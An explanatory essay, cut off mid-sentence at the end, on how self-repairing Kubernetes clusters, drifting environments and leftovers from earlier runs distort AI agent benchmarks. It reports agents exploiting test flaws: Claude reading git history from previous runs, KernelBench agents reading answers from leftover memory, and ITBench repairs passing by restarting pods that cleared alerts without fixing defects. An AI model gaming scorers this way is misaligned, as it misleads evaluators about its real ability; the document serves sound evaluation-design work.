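# Why self-repairing infrastructure and changing environments make agent testing brittle

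## What an agent test assumes about its environment

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading what they return. Developers test an agent by letting it act in an environment, which is everything the agent observes or acts on during the test, including servers, websites, data and the tools themselves. Software called the harness sets up the environment, runs the agent and scores the result. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. If the environment changes between two runs, the same agent can pass the first and fail the second, and the scores don't show whether the agent or the environment caused the difference.

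Willem Pienaar ran into this at Cleric, where he is co-founder and technical head. When a monitoring alert reports a problem in a customer's software, Cleric's agent searches logs, metrics and code for the cause. In *Everything Hard About Building AI Agents Today*, a June 2025 conversation from MLOps Community, Pienaar described how his team first tested the agent. They set up real projects and clusters of machines on Google's cloud and tried to keep them broken.

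The clusters kept recovering because Kubernetes, the widely used software that ran the applications on them, restarts whatever has stopped, and most of the engineering around such systems serves the same end. The logs and time series also changed within five minutes, so a second run read different data from the first. If the agent passed once and then failed, the team had to ask, "Is it this environment that's changed or is it my agent?" Pienaar concluded that the environment then needs its own monitor. The team also sometimes had to fill an environment with past data, and when it loaded the wrong data by accident, it had to delete the accounts and start again. Cleric has since moved to simulations. All this comes from one engineer's spoken account, and he gave no figures for how often a test went wrong, though he said everyone in his field was testing on real clusters at the time.

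### The parts of a test

An agent test has five parts: a task, a starting state, a set of tools, the agent, and a scorer. In a case like Cleric's, the task is to explain an alert, the starting state is a cluster with a known fault, and the tools let the agent query logs and metrics. The scorer compares the agent's diagnosis with the fault the testers introduced.

Other tests score what the agent did to the environment. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Because these tests check the environment directly, anything besides the agent that changes the environment can also change the score.

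Chen, Shetty and colleagues, in *AIOpsLab*, a framework for testing agents that operate cloud services, put the structure into symbols. A test problem is a tuple

P = (T, C, S)

where T is the task (detecting a fault, locating it, explaining it or repairing it), C is the context, and S is the expected solution. The context includes E, the operational environment in which the problem occurs. Neither E nor S carries a time in this notation, and for a single run that does no harm. But a run on Monday takes place in Monday's environment and a run on Tuesday in Tuesday's. Comparing the two is a comparison of agents only under four assumptions:

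- Both runs begin from the same state.
- During each run, nothing changes except through the agent or by the tester's design. (A test may well include simulated traffic or a fault that strikes halfway through.)
- The stored correct answer is still correct.
- Neither run finds traces of an earlier one.

In practice, "the same" conditions are ones close enough for the results to be comparable. A different timestamp in a log that no agent reads, for example, is harmless. How close they must be depends on what the agent looks at, which the tester often can't know in advance.

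*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns much of this into a checklist. It recommends that test builders clear all old data and state before each new task, verify the correct answers, make the setup fully reproducible, and freeze it on release. It advises against relying on websites that keep changing. Builders should also state the versions of their tools, make sure that outside services are available, and stop the test when a service fails. In WebArena, a test of agents that browse websites, limits on how fast an agent could send requests kept agents from solving tasks, so failing a task did not prove that an agent lacked the skill. Zhu and colleagues' standard is that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed fell short of this standard,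 though they count flaws in the tasks as well as in the environment.

### Flaky and hermetic tests

Software engineers had this problem long before agents. They call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail when what it tests has not changed. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree.

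An average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before release. At a rate of 1.5%, about 15 were likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the code. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Engineers often ignored failures, including real ones. Google's defences included rerunning failed tests and letting engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. For a 15-minute test, that meant waiting 45 minutes to learn of a real fault.

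Rerunning a test does not fix the cause of its failure. The other approach is to make the test hermetic, or sealed off from outside influence. Google's testing blog described this in October 2012 as a "server in a box", meaning that the entire server can start and work on a single machine with no network connection. A later talk by a Google engineer, *How we use Hermetic Ephemeral Test Environments at Google* (ICST 2023), described a stricter practice in which each test can get its own fresh copy of the system, which the infrastructure tears down afterwards. This eliminates calls to services that other teams own and faults in the network between them. It also prevents a test from failing because another left data behind or wrote to the same records at the same time. The drawback is that a complex system can take ten to thirty minutes to start. The speaker said that flakiness fell significantly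 but gave no figure.

A seal of this kind would not have answered Pienaar's question, though, because it blocks only outside influences. The software that repairs a Kubernetes cluster is part of the cluster and keeps running inside the sealed environment.

### Why agents are more exposed

A conventional test makes a fixed series of calls and checks the replies. If a log line changes and no check reads it, the result stays the same. An agent reads what comes back and decides from it what to do next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write out a run as one long sequence:

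τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening instructions, each G is text the model generates (tool calls included), each R is what the environment returns, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. The model produces G₃ from everything to its left. Suppose R₂ contains a line, absent from yesterday's run, showing that a server has just restarted. That line is now part of the input to every later step, and a run with many steps has many places where such a line can appear.

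The model's output also varies between runs. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues tested every combination of three open models, two versions of the software that lets a model act as an agent, and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved by an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten passes. A temperature of 0 should in theory remove the randomness, but the spread remained because the software that serves the models introduces small differences of its own, for instance through rounding and the way it batches requests. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then reached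 different solutions.

The environment in that experiment was a code repository with its unit tests, which is about as static as environments get. Most of the spread in scores presumably came from the models, but the experiment does not separate their effect from the environment's, and a live cluster or website would add variation of its own. Developers use such scores to decide which models to release, so a misleading score can lead them to release a model that is less safe than its tests suggested.

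Scores on tasks that span several applications can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averages hide this variation. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one unchanged configuration five times, and the overall score barely changed, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 individual test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The evaluators deliberately picked a mid-range model that they expected to be inconsistent, so half is not a typical rate. Still, a developer who looks at one task at a time, as Pienaar's team did when a run failed, sees the least stable results. Another possible answer to Pienaar's question, besides a change in the agent or the environment, is that the model took a different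 path.

### What earlier runs leave behind

A test environment can change for three reasons. It may repair itself, as Cleric's clusters did. The outside world may change, as when a shop updates its prices but the test's stored answer stays the same. Or the agent may alter something that later runs also use, which can spoil a test even in a closed laboratory with no self-repairing cluster or live web access.

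Agents change their environment as they work by creating files, installing packages, editing code and storing intermediate results. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents on reasoning tasks, warns that without an explicit reset, later tasks may inherit these changes unnoticed, making the results depend on the order in which the tasks ran.

Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of past changes to a code repository) from previous runs. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar problem in KernelBench, a test in which agents write code for graphics processors. Its harness did not clear the correct results from the processor's memory, so agents could obtain them by reading beyond their own part of that memory. Leftovers from earlier runs can also lower scores. Old files, cached data or exhausted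 memory can make many runs fail together, and the failures then look like repeated evidence against the agent even though they share a single cause.

Contamination also undermines estimates of repeated success. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs should pass three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, but only if the runs are independent. If the first run leaves behind something that helps the second and third, the runs are not independent and the 42% estimate no longer applies.

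Resetting the environment is the obvious fix, but it is easy to get wrong. In a small demonstration for *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed a fixed list of tool calls, with no model involved, against a local service that could acknowledge a write request before carrying it out. The delay was 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run A requested a write and ended. Run B then started with fresh task files but the same service, and it succeeded if the service still held B's own starting value at scoring. In all 150 pairs of runs with a delay, A's write arrived late and replaced that value, turning B's success into a failure. This happened in none of the 50 pairs without a delay.

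Failures fell from 150 in 200 to 0 in 200 when each run had its own storage. They also fell to 0 when a reset waited for A's write to finish, then restored the starting value and checked it. A reset that does not wait gives no protection, because the pending write can overwrite the restored value. The two researchers chose the delays, so 150 in 200 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The demonstration does show that B can fail even when B itself has not changed, and that fresh task files alone are not enough to prevent this.

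The public documentation of agent tests often doesn't let a reader judge whether one run could affect another. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the documentation for ten tests. Eight explicitly described how state is reset or deliberately kept, but only three gave explicit reasons to treat runs as separate. For six, they found nothing about operations still unfinished at the time of scoring. One person classified the documentation, and the private versions of the tests may have safeguards that it omits. Still, runs have affected one another in practice. The paper cites a UK AI Security Institute report of cyber tests in which agents in later runs found and used material that an earlier agent had left.

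Whether a leftover counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. An assistant that works in the same workspace for weeks will encounter its own old files, so a test of such an assistant should include them, provided that the testers treat the connected runs as one long trial. *SWE-Residual* (2026) studies leftovers deliberately. It collected the altered states that agents left behind after failed attempts at coding tasks, excluding incidental debris such as caches and logs, and used 198 of these states as starting points for other agents. Unlike the leftovers in a contaminated test, these states were chosen and recorded by the testers, who can give every agent the same one.

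## How self-repairing infrastructure undoes a test fault

Cleric's clusters kept recovering because software inside a Kubernetes cluster keeps working towards the state its users have specified. Users write down that state instead of starting and stopping programs one by one. The software can therefore undo a fault that a tester introduces, and whether the fault is still there when the agent looks depends on where the tester put it.

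### The reconciliation loop

A Kubernetes cluster is a set of machines, called nodes, that run applications in containers. A container is a packaged program isolated from others on the same machine. A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, made up of one or more containers that it starts and replaces together.

Programs known as controllers do most of the repair work. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, part of the official documentation, compares them to a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to it. In Kubernetes, an object's "spec" field holds the setting, or declared state. The controller then repeats a loop called reconciliation:

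1. It reads the declared state, for example "two pods of this application".
2. It reads the current state and finds one pod.
3. It compares the two and finds one pod missing.
4. It requests a new pod.
5. It goes back to the beginning.

The loop responds the same way whether a crash, a tester's command or an agent's mistake removed the pod, because each leaves the same difference between the desired and actual state.

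Other mechanisms repair smaller or larger failures. When a container exits but its pod survives, the kubelet, a program that manages the containers on each node, restarts the container in place. The first restart is immediate, according to Kubernetes' *Container Restarts*. If the container keeps crashing, the kubelet waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and so on up to five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5593*, a proposal to make that maximum adjustable. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Fix Kubernetes CrashLoopBackOff Errors* reports that these delays are still the defaults in version 1.36 and that the delay resets after the container has run successfully for ten minutes. Kubernetes also has a faster schedule, with delays from one second to 60, but it is off by default.

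A container that crashes as soon as it starts would therefore restart at roughly 0, 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 seconds after its first crash, and every five minutes from then on. These waits can mislead an agent that has fixed the problem. Suppose the container crashes because it cannot reach a database, and the agent repairs the database at 320 seconds. The kubelet will not restart the container until about 610 seconds. If the agent checks a minute after the repair, it finds the application still down and may undo a correct repair.

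The kubelet also runs periodic health checks called probes, which Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes. If a container fails its liveness probe repeatedly, the kubelet restarts it even though the program is still running. A failed readiness probe stops traffic to the pod but leaves the container running. When a node stops working or loses its connection, Kubernetes marks the pods on it as failed, and controllers can create replacements on other nodes.

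An autoscaler changes the declared number of pods as load rises and falls, so if a tester overloads a service, the cluster may add capacity before the agent starts. Some teams also keep the declared state in a code repository and run a tool such as Argo CD, which can restore the cluster's settings when they differ from those files. Administrators can adjust the timing of many of these responses, so the same fault may last longer on one cluster than on another even if both run the same version of Kubernetes.

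### One deletion, two agents

For a master's project, *Evaluating Kubernetes Built-In Self-Healing Across Local and Cloud Environments*, Coker (2025) ran a simple web service as two pods on each of two single-node clusters, one on a laptop and one on a rented Amazon server. Coker deleted one pod while a load generator sent steady traffic. A replacement was ready after about eight seconds on the laptop and about two on the Amazon server. Throughput on the laptop dipped by roughly 10%, and the error rate stayed below 1% on both.

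Suppose a tester uses this deletion as the fault and asks agents what is wrong with the service. On the laptop, an agent that checks five seconds after the deletion finds one working pod and another still starting. It may also find the deleted pod, which has 30 seconds by default to shut down. The stored answer, "a pod is missing", is correct at that point, but an agent that checks after a minute finds two healthy pods and normal traffic, so the answer is then wrong. On the Amazon server, the answer is already wrong five seconds after the deletion.

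Suppose the tester instead writes a wrong port number into the declared state. A port is the numbered channel through which a program receives network traffic. Requests to the service fail, but no controller corrects the number, because controllers only make the running system match the declared state. If an agent deletes the pods to try to fix the problem, Kubernetes replaces them, but the port number is still wrong.

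| Fault | What the agent finds after 5 seconds | What the agent finds after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted pod, replacement ready in 8 seconds | One pod ready, one starting | Two pods ready |
| Deleted pod, replacement ready in 2 seconds | Two pods ready | Two pods ready |
| Wrong port in the declared state | Requests fail | Requests fail |

Agents usually take more than a minute to diagnose a failure. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failure problems in live Kubernetes clusters. Mean time to a diagnosis ranged from 114 to 675 seconds across combinations of agent, model and test conditions, counting timed-out runs as 30 minutes. The agents issued about 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair.

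An eight-second fault would be gone for nearly all of an agent's investigation. If the fault lasted two or three minutes, fast agents would investigate a broken system while slow ones would investigate a system that had already recovered, so the test would compare their speed as well as their skill at diagnosis.

### Which faults last

The controller's loop explains the difference between the deleted pod and the wrong port. The controller compares the declared state with the current state it observes. When the two differ, it changes the system until the observed state matches the declared one.

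If a fault changes only the observed state, as deleting a pod does, the controller restores the system to match the declared state. If the fault changes the declared state, the controller moves the system to the faulty state and holds it there. If the fault affects something that appears in neither state, the two still match, so the controller does nothing and the fault remains.

Coker's other experiments show faults that those checks don't detect. A program that kept the laptop's processors busy for a minute cut the web service from around 6,000 requests a second to about 245 and raised the average response time from about 10 milliseconds to more than 200. Kubernetes reported the pods as healthy throughout and took no action, because they were still running and passing their probes.

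The rule is harder to apply when declarations come in layers. One fault in *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures in Kubernetes, is an application whose declared number of pods is zero. This fault lasts on a plain cluster because Kubernetes keeps the number of pods at the declared value. But many applications have an operator, a controller that manages one application and its objects. In *Why killing pods is not enough* (July 2026), Red Hat set the declared number of pods to zero for cert-manager, which manages security certificates. After 2.1 seconds its operator restored the number to one, and the application was available again after 5.3 seconds. A repository tool can undo a tester's edit in the same way. For the fault to last, the tester has to change the topmost declaration, which no other software will overwrite.

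A defect can also last without causing trouble. A taint is a mark on a node that keeps pods away unless they explicitly tolerate it. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester who taints one node may see no failure, because Kubernetes can place a new pod on another suitable node. The taint remains in the declared state, but the agent has no symptom to investigate.

Some controllers respond to the damage but cannot fix its cause. One SREGym problem simulates a failing disk that returns intermittent errors when programs read files. The databases on that node crash, and Kubernetes can restart them, but restarting them does not repair the disk. In other cases, the repair mechanism itself causes the failure. Cloud-OpsBench includes liveness probes that check the wrong port. These probes fail even when the application is working, so the kubelet keeps restarting the container.

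### Defects and symptoms

Clark and colleagues therefore advise people who build tests to "inject defects, not symptoms." Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to test how it responds. Chaos-engineering tools, which companies use to check that their services survive trouble, typically kill pods, drop network packets or slow down processors. Clark and colleagues count these as symptoms. In a real incident, they would have a cause, such as a bad setting or a bug, that an engineer could find and fix.

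When a chaos tool drops packets, the application itself has no fault to repair. The packets stop disappearing when the tool stops, so the only effective fix is to stop the tool. In two earlier live benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault-injection tools run as identifiable pods that an agent can find and disable. Doing so may take some skill, but it doesn't test whether the agent can repair a cloud service. SREGym hides its injection software from the agent and makes many of its changes directly in Kubernetes' configuration, so that a bad setting remains for the agent to correct.

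The objection is strongest for tests of repair. An agent that only has to diagnose a fault doesn't need a way to fix it, and a tool that keeps dropping packets produces a lasting symptom. Cloud-OpsBench uses one such tool, ChaosBlade, for processor load, network delay and packet loss. The benchmark's agents work from recordings, so they couldn't stop the tool anyway.

Its results still give the objection some support. On TrainTicket, a sample application with 41 services, GPT-5 correctly named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 88% of easy cases and in none of the hard ones. The best of the eleven models reached 29% on the hard cases. ChaosBlade produced all the hard cases, and Wang and colleagues note that the injection leaves no explicit clue. They attribute the low scores to the difficulty of telling the source of a slowdown from its effects on dozens of other services.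 That probably explains much of the result, but the agents also had no faulty setting or line of code to find.

SREGym does not follow its own distinction perfectly. Its faults include killed processes, overloaded hardware and heavier client traffic, which are much like the faults that chaos tools inject. A simulated disk error also lasts only as long as the software simulating it keeps running. But engineers do encounter failing disks in practice, and they can respond by moving a database to another machine. It may be more useful for testers to ask whether the agent could fix the fault with an action that would also make sense in a real incident.

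### Failures that outlast their trigger

The faults described so far disappear too soon, but a metastable failure lasts longer than the brief disturbance that triggers it. The disturbance pushes the system into a bad state that then sustains itself.

Clark and colleagues built one in a sample hotel-booking application. Its services call one another over the network, and the researchers set each call to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They sent the application 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloaded the processors. Calls took longer than 50 milliseconds, so the services retried them, and the retries created more work.

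A little arithmetic shows how bad this can get. If each request leads to one call, and every attempt times out and is followed at once by another, the load can reach

3,000 × (1 + 30) = 93,000 attempts per second.

Suppose the application can handle 10,000 attempts a second. Normally 3,000 arrive each second, the answers come back in time and there are no retries. Once the processor overload delays the answers, retries push the load past 10,000. The retries then keep the answers late, even after the processors are free again. With the same settings and traffic, the application can be working or collapsed, depending on what happened to it earlier.

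Kubernetes often can't fix a metastable failure, because the pods do not crash and a controller that counts them has none to replace. Each of SREGym's metastable problems pairs a fault in the application's settings with a resource limit that leaves the system too little spare capacity. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent has to look for it in the configuration. No agent identified both the fault and the limit in any run, though some restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the application, which cleared the backlog.

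In one failed run, a setting made programs clear unused memory far too often. The agent never inspected the setting. It noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that someone had used the chaos tool "tc netem" to add 150 milliseconds of delay in each direction. Coker had simulated a slow network with this Linux tool, but nobody had used it here. The model may have picked up the habit of blaming chaos tools from tests or tutorials in which that was the right answer, but one run can't establish that.

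Metastable failures also make a test harder to reset. If a harness ends the processor overload and immediately starts the next run, the next agent may get an application that is still collapsed. The tester has to restart the application and check that it has recovered.

### What repair does to the evidence

Repair can remove the evidence of a fault even when the cause remains. When the kubelet restarts a container, the usual command for reading logs returns the new container's logs. To see why the old one crashed, an agent has to add the option "--previous", as Civo's *Kubernetes pod lifecycle* explains. The option goes back only one container, so after a second restart the agent can't read the log of the original crash unless the cluster has copied it to separate storage.

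More evidence disappears when a controller replaces the whole pod. The new pod usually has a different name, so an agent that looks up the old name gets an error. Its restart count also starts at zero. Kubernetes records events, short notes such as "killed container" or "could not place pod", but deletes them after a period that administrators can set. Two agents may therefore face the same wrong port but have different evidence about when the trouble started.

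Missing evidence can be a clue, but agents don't always use it. Wang and colleagues read through failed diagnoses and found agents that treated an absent pod, or the lack of logs from a failed component, as uninformative. They chose the cases to illustrate kinds of error, so they don't report how often this error occurs.

Repair leaves some traces. If one pod is a minute old and its neighbour has been running for three weeks, something has probably replaced the younger one. An agent that arrives a minute after a deletion could reasonably work this out, though it might not be able to tell a crash from a deliberate deletion. But the tester designed a task in which the agent reads the current state of the cluster, as it would five seconds after the deletion. After a minute, the agent has a different task, because it has to reconstruct a past incident from whatever evidence remains.

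### Whether the same injection produces the same fault

Wang and colleagues argue that even if a fault lasts, the same injection can vary in severity, duration and scope between live runs. In their example, a 500-millisecond network delay causes cascading timeouts in one run, while in another a retry succeeds and the delay has little effect.

The mechanisms above make this argument plausible. A stall of a few seconds might fall between two health probes in one run and coincide with a probe in the next. Kubernetes might place a replacement pod on a busy node or an idle one. In the hotel-booking application, a slightly shorter overload might not start the retry storm.

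But Wang and colleagues do not measure this variation. They cite it as the reason for recording each incident once and replaying it, and they report no experiment that repeats one injection many times on a live cluster and compares the results. Their closest figure comes from building the benchmark, when 46 of 800 planned faults failed to produce stable or diagnosable symptoms even after up to three rounds of correction. Because that figure counts only faults the team could not get to work, it is weak evidence of how much a working fault varies.

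Coker's results differ between two clusters, one on a laptop and one on an Amazon server, rather than between repeated runs on one cluster. The same processor load cut throughput by about 96% on the laptop and about 14% on the Amazon server, although each cluster had two virtual processors. A network delay of 200 milliseconds with 1% packet loss instead cut the Amazon server's throughput from about 4,490 requests a second to below 500, while the laptop stayed near its normal 6,050.

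The laptop's network result is hard to believe as a measurement of resilience. The load generator kept 50 connections open. If each connection handles one request at a time and each request takes at least 0.2 seconds, the most they can complete is

50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 requests per second.

A rate near 6,050 suggests that most of the traffic never passed through the delay. If so, the laptop hardly received the fault, so its rate doesn't show that it handled the fault better than the Amazon server did. A tester who looked only at the injection command would have recorded the two tests as identical.

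The size of the variation is still unknown. To measure it, someone would have to inject the same fault repeatedly into fresh copies of the same cluster, with no agent present, and record what happens. Without those measurements, nobody can tell how much a live cluster adds to the spread in scores that Bjarnason and colleagues found with static code repositories.

### When repair fails

A tester cannot assume that the system will repair a fault either. Red Hat's article introduces operator-chaos, a tool that tests whether operators restore what they are supposed to manage. Killing a pod is a weak test of an operator because Kubernetes' standard controllers bring the pod back whether the operator works or not. The tool therefore also deletes network services, changes labels, withdraws permissions and corrupts the reference to an application's software image. It classifies the operator as resilient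 if it restores the full declared state in time, degraded if it keeps running without correcting the change, and failed if it crashes or stops reconciling. A fourth verdict covers inconclusive tests.

The cert-manager operator passed all 18 tests in the published demonstration. Red Hat describes its recovery times as consistently under five seconds, but the listed times range from 1.8 to 12.4 seconds, and seven of them exceed five. The article also claims that most operators silently fail when something like this happens. That may be true, but the article gives no count, and its only worked example is cert-manager, which passed every test.

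Repair that occasionally fails may be worse for agent tests than repair that always works. If an operator always restores a deleted service within a few seconds, the tester soon notices and picks another fault. If the operator usually restores the service but sometimes gets stuck, the same fault can leave one agent with a healthy system and another with an outage.

Testers can also disable the repair process. Cloud-OpsBench has 40 cases in which part of the infrastructure is down, including some without a working scheduler, the program that assigns new pods to nodes. In those cases, a controller still requests a replacement for a deleted pod, but the replacement waits because nothing assigns it to a node. The deletion that lasted eight seconds on Coker's laptop would last until somebody restored the scheduler.

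## How recovery without the agent distorts scores

When a system recovers by itself during a test, the scorer can credit the agent with a recovery that the agent did not cause. It can also mark the agent's correct description of the fault as wrong because the fault is gone.

When Coker deleted a pod on a laptop, Kubernetes replaced it in about eight seconds. Suppose an agent asked to repair the service reads logs for a minute, restarts an unrelated program and reports that it has finished. The scorer finds two healthy pods and records a successful repair. If the task is only to diagnose the fault, an agent might work out from the new pod's age that somebody deleted the old one. A scorer that checks this answer against the live cluster finds no pod missing and marks the answer wrong. Comparing the diagnosis with a stored answer would avoid that, but it would fail an agent that truthfully reports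 a healthy cluster.

### What alerts and final states miss

An alert is a rule that fires when a measurement stays past a threshold for long enough. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 44 such rules, in which an agent looks after a live application while faults keep arriving. Part of the agent's score depends on whether it assigns alerts to the right incidents, but the benchmark judges repairs by other evidence. If it judged repairs by alerts, the results would depend on the thresholds and durations set in the rules.

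One rule fires when more than 10% of requests to the application fail for a minute and there are enough requests to judge. The alert clears when failures fall to 8%, or when traffic drops too low. Another rule fires when Kubernetes should be running pods for a service but none is available. An agent that sets the declared number of pods to zero clears that alert while the service is still down. Other alerts may then fire, but a scorer that watches only the original one would record a repair. Alerts can also continue after a correct repair. One rule fires if any container has restarted in the past ten minutes, so it can keep firing for several minutes after the problem is fixed.

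A scorer that reads the final state avoids stale alerts, but it checks only one moment. A container that keeps crashing can look healthy between crashes, and a repaired one can look broken while the kubelet waits to restart it. The score also depends on which part of the state the scorer reads. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that diagnoses and repairs cloud systems. In one of its test problems, a service started with the wrong program file. Every pod was healthy, yet 115 of 117 requests failed over ten seconds. A scorer that only counted healthy pods would have passed an agent that did nothing. Stratus also checked the requests, kept investigating and replaced the file, after which none of 120 requests failed.

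An agent that checks its own work can make the same mistake as a scorer and credit itself with recovery it didn't cause. Stratus carries out a repair as a batch of up to 20 commands, then undoes the batch if the failure has become more severe. It measures severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Suppose there are five alerts, each with a weight of one. During the batch, Kubernetes clears three and the agent's commands set off two new ones. Severity falls from five to four, so Stratus keeps the harmful commands. Its safety guarantee assumes that only one agent at a time changes the system, but Kubernetes' controllers change it too.

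Detection tests, in which the agent only reports whether something is wrong, need some runs without a fault. Of 32 detection problems in AIOpsLab, Stratus with GPT-4o passed all 29 that contained a fault and failed all three that did not. A program that always answers "yes" would get the same score, 90.6%. If a fault clears before the agent looks, that program still gets credit, but an agent that correctly reports a healthy system does not.

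Clear cases of false blame are harder to find in published results. In an AIOpsLab problem where the tester kills a pod, Stratus detected that something was wrong but failed to locate the fault, possibly because Kubernetes had already replaced the pod. But Stratus also failed to locate a fault caused by a wrong program file, which doesn't go away by itself, so self-repair is only one possible explanation for the first failure.

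### The ITBench restarts

False credit is much better documented. *ITBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark with an initial set of 102 IT scenarios, including some in which agents must repair a Kubernetes application. According to Clark and colleagues, a generic loop that restarts pods can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. They cite the Stratus paper, which reports something slightly different.

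Chen and colleagues ran Stratus with GPT-4o on the 18 problems, and it solved nine. In eight problems, restarting the failing pod removed the injected fault, because the fault injector could not identify the replacement pod. Stratus tended to restart the failing pods one by one, and these restarts passed because ITBench scored repairs mainly by whether alerts were absent straight afterwards.

The paper therefore describes what one agent did and does not test a generic loop. Stratus also made other changes, including switching containers to software images that didn't exist and then correcting the mistake. A generic loop would probably have worked, given how the injector lost track of the pods, but that is an inference. Whether the defect remained is also debatable. The injected fault disappeared with the old pod, but in a real system a wrong setting or a failing disk would have survived the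 restart. Chen and colleagues warn that the strategy may not work in reality.

Restarting is a legitimate repair in some incidents, and engineers often do it before they know the cause. But scores on these eight problems don't separate an agent that had good reason to restart a pod from one that restarts everything. Anything else that replaced the pod, such as the loss of its machine, would presumably have cleared the fault too. Restarts are also common among agents. In SREGym, the command family that Claude Code and Codex used for restarting applications made up 29% to 40% of their changes to the system.

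The loophole had a large effect on the results. Stratus scored 50% on ITBench, compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent, but it solved only one of the ten problems outside the eight. It is unknown how much of the 9.2% also came from restarts. The restarts also hid a difference between versions of Stratus. Removing its ability to undo failed repairs cut its success rate from 69.2% to 23.1% on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems but made no difference on ITBench. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of difference on ITBench to the restarts, which let Stratus clear alerts without trying riskier changes that it might have needed to undo.

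It is unclear whether the live version of ITBench now scores repairs differently. Clark and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026 but relied on the 2025 paper. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, published results from a version in which agents inspect recorded incidents and name the components responsible. Restarting a pod can't help there, but that version doesn't test repair. Rerunning the live problems with a script that restarts every failing pod would show whether the scoring has changed.

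### Checking the fault as well as the symptoms

Each SREGym problem has its own repair check, which starts when the agent submits its work. The check tests whether the injected fault is resolved and the system is healthy again. It covers what users experience, such as the share of requests that succeed, and the condition of the cluster, through the application's processes and the state of Kubernetes.

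In the wrong-port example from the previous section, an agent that only restarts the pods would fail this kind of check, because the port is still wrong and requests still fail. An agent that corrects the port but breaks another part of the application should fail too. With metastable failures, a restarted application can work briefly and then collapse again. Clark and colleagues say the check has to keep monitoring the system to tell recovery from relapse.

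Such checks take work, because somebody has to decide what counts as resolved for each problem. A check that accepts only one fix could also reject a sensible workaround. Even a good check shows only that the system recovered, not whether the agent was responsible.

In SREGym's tests, when an agent's diagnosis was wrong, its repair still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the test conditions. Clark and colleagues observed that some agents matched a symptom to a familiar fix without understanding the cause, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried again. In runs without background disturbances, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Both behaviours are plausible explanations for the successful repairs, especially as SREGym favours faults that Kubernetes can't undo.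 But a fault that cleared by itself would also result in a healthy system despite a wrong diagnosis.

### When the benchmark removes the fault

In SRE-Marathon's main runs, the benchmark removes every fault after four to twelve minutes, whatever the agent does. Tian and colleagues therefore need rules for which recoveries to credit to the agent. Before the benchmark removes the fault, the agent must complete an action on a service that the fault could affect. The fault's symptom check must then return to healthy and stay there. If the symptom never appeared, the scorer instead checks that the faulty code or setting has the correct content again.

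Tian and colleagues illustrate the rules with four invented faults:

| What happened | Credit for repair |
|---|---|
| The agent rolled back the faulty service, which stayed healthy until the benchmark removed the fault | Yes |
| The agent restarted the service, which recovered and then failed again | No |
| The service recovered only when the benchmark removed the fault | No |
| No symptom appeared, and the scorer could not verify a correction | No |

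The agent repaired one of four faults, or 25%. A scorer that checked the services only at the end of the run, after the benchmark had removed every fault, could have found all four healthy and reported 100%.

The denominator includes every injected fault, even those whose symptoms disappear before the next measurement. If the scorer dropped them, an agent that repaired a fault quickly might get no credit for it. But keeping them also lowers the highest possible score. If 6 of 60 faults vanish before any agent can act, even a perfect agent can repair at most 54, or 90%. That is tolerable when the same six vanish for every agent, but in a live system, different faults may vanish for different agents.

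The rules also give credit based on when and where an agent acted, without checking whether its action caused the recovery. An agent that restarts a service downstream of a fault gets credit if the fault then happens to clear. Some of the repairs that Tian and colleagues credited followed actions on a service other than the faulty one. These repairs may have been genuine, but the rules don't distinguish them from coincidental recoveries. False credit can't have inflated the scores much, however, because no method got credit for repairing more than 2.4% of faults. The method that reached 2.4% was a fixed script with no language model, which restarted, rolled back or scaled up services according to which alert fired.

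### Measuring damage against a run without an agent

A no-action run has the same faults and workload as an agent's run, but no agent intervenes. It shows what the system does by itself. Tian and colleagues use one to measure how much an agent reduced or increased the harm to users. They define the damage in a run as

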